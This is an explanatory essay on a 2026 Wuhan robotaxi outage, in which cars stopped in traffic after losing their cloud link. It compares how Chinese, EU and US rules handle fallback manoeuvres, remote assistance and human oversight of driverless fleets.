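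The police blamed a suspected system failure. According to 数智研究社, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk response of stopping where they were. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish its findings. FintecDaily reported that by 5 September Apollo Go had still not disclosed what set off the failure or what the company had changed. The cloud explanation is plausible and widely repeated, but without that disclosure outsiders can't check it.

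If this explanation is correct, the cars in Wuhan stopped because they lost the connection that was supposed to let people supervise them, so every car that depended on the cloud service could fail in the same minute. In San Francisco, the cars could still reach the assistants, but the assistants were too slow.

A car that loses its link could instead keep driving on its own software to a suitable place to stop, such as the next exit from an elevated road. Nobody could recall the car or speak to its passenger during that drive, but for a few minutes that risk is probably smaller than the risk of standing in a fast lane. The passenger's emergency line should also use a separate connection, so that one fault doesn't cut off both the car and the person inside.

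Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day, and the effects spread beyond the city. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, reported on 23 July that China had reinstated robotaxi authorisations after suspending them for several months. In early August riders could again call cars in three outlying districts of Wuhan. Service was uneven, and in one district users waited a long time without any car accepting their order.

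### China's standard for cars that lose help

China was already writing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving. 数智研究社 reports that the draft completed on 16 June 2026 directly addressed failures like Wuhan's. Under the draft, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must respond reasonably and can't leave the problem to remote staff.

The authorities issued the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* explains that it replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and makes compliance a condition of selling these vehicles. TechNode notes that the final text also covers remote assistance.

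In *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (唐, 2026), a drafter of China's new national standard for automated driving says that a car that can drive itself without a driver as backup must respond by moving to a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic. Bryant Walker Smith has wanted this kind of minimum for the minimal risk condition, and stopping in a lane on a ring road would not meet it.

Companies have to present a safety file and pass track, road and simulation tests, but these may not show whether 100 cars could all get out of traffic at once. A car that finds a lay-by in a test may find it full when the whole fleet is looking for one. A tester could simulate this by cutting the connection to every car in a district at rush hour and counting how many are still in a traffic lane five minutes later.

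### What the law requires of supervisors

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the clearest legal requirement that people understand the AI systems they oversee. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it misbehaves, interpret its output and override it. They must also be aware of automation bias and have a stop button or similar means of halting the system in a safe state, which for a robotaxi should rule out stopping on an elevated road.

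But Article 14 mostly doesn't apply directly to robotaxis, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate rules on type approval, under which an authority must approve a design before sale. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so Article 14 may influence them later.

The Act applies more directly to traffic control. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. A learned policy that runs a network of traffic signals would probably qualify if its failure could endanger people. A robotaxi dispatcher is harder to classify, because it affects traffic but doesn't manage it. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

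American rules concentrate on getting cars out of the way. In July 2026 NHTSA issued a demand over driverless cars that had blocked emergency crews. Moving the car solves a crew's immediate problem, even if nobody knows why it stopped.

California's rules are more specific. Since 2018 the state has required a communication link that gives remote staff a driverless car's location and status and lets them talk to its passengers. It also has the 30-second limit for answering first responders and now the two-minute rule for emergency areas. Under Assembly Bill 1777, officials send a company an electronic message that marks out an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This is one of the few rules anywhere that require a company to act on a whole group of cars. It doesn't require every car to be gone within two minutes, and a car waiting in a queue for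 an assistant might not be able to obey.

| Rule | What has to happen | Does anyone have to understand the system? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can monitor, override and safely stop a high-risk system | Yes |
| China's GB 44721-2026, on minimal risk | The car reaches a safe place by itself | No |
| Shanghai's staffing and recovery rules | Enough officers are on duty, and someone sets out within 15 minutes | Not explicitly |
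| California's 30-second rule | A person answers the phone | No |
| California's emergency-area orders | The company directs its fleet away within two minutes | No |

A draft revision of China's national road traffic law, described in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, would also have the authorities assess the risks of automated driving functions and let them order a manufacturer to suspend a dangerous one. They would need some understanding of the problem to use this power well, because an order that is too broad removes safe cars along with faulty ones.

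Rules that require only a result are easier to check, because an inspector can time a phone call or count the cars left in an area but can't easily measure whether a supervisor understood what the fleet was doing. One way to test understanding is to freeze the display during a simulated emergency, as the drone researchers did, and ask the supervisor how many cars are stuck, what they have in common and what will happen in the next five minutes. The drill should include a failed connection, since a car that has lost its connection can't receive an order to leave an area.
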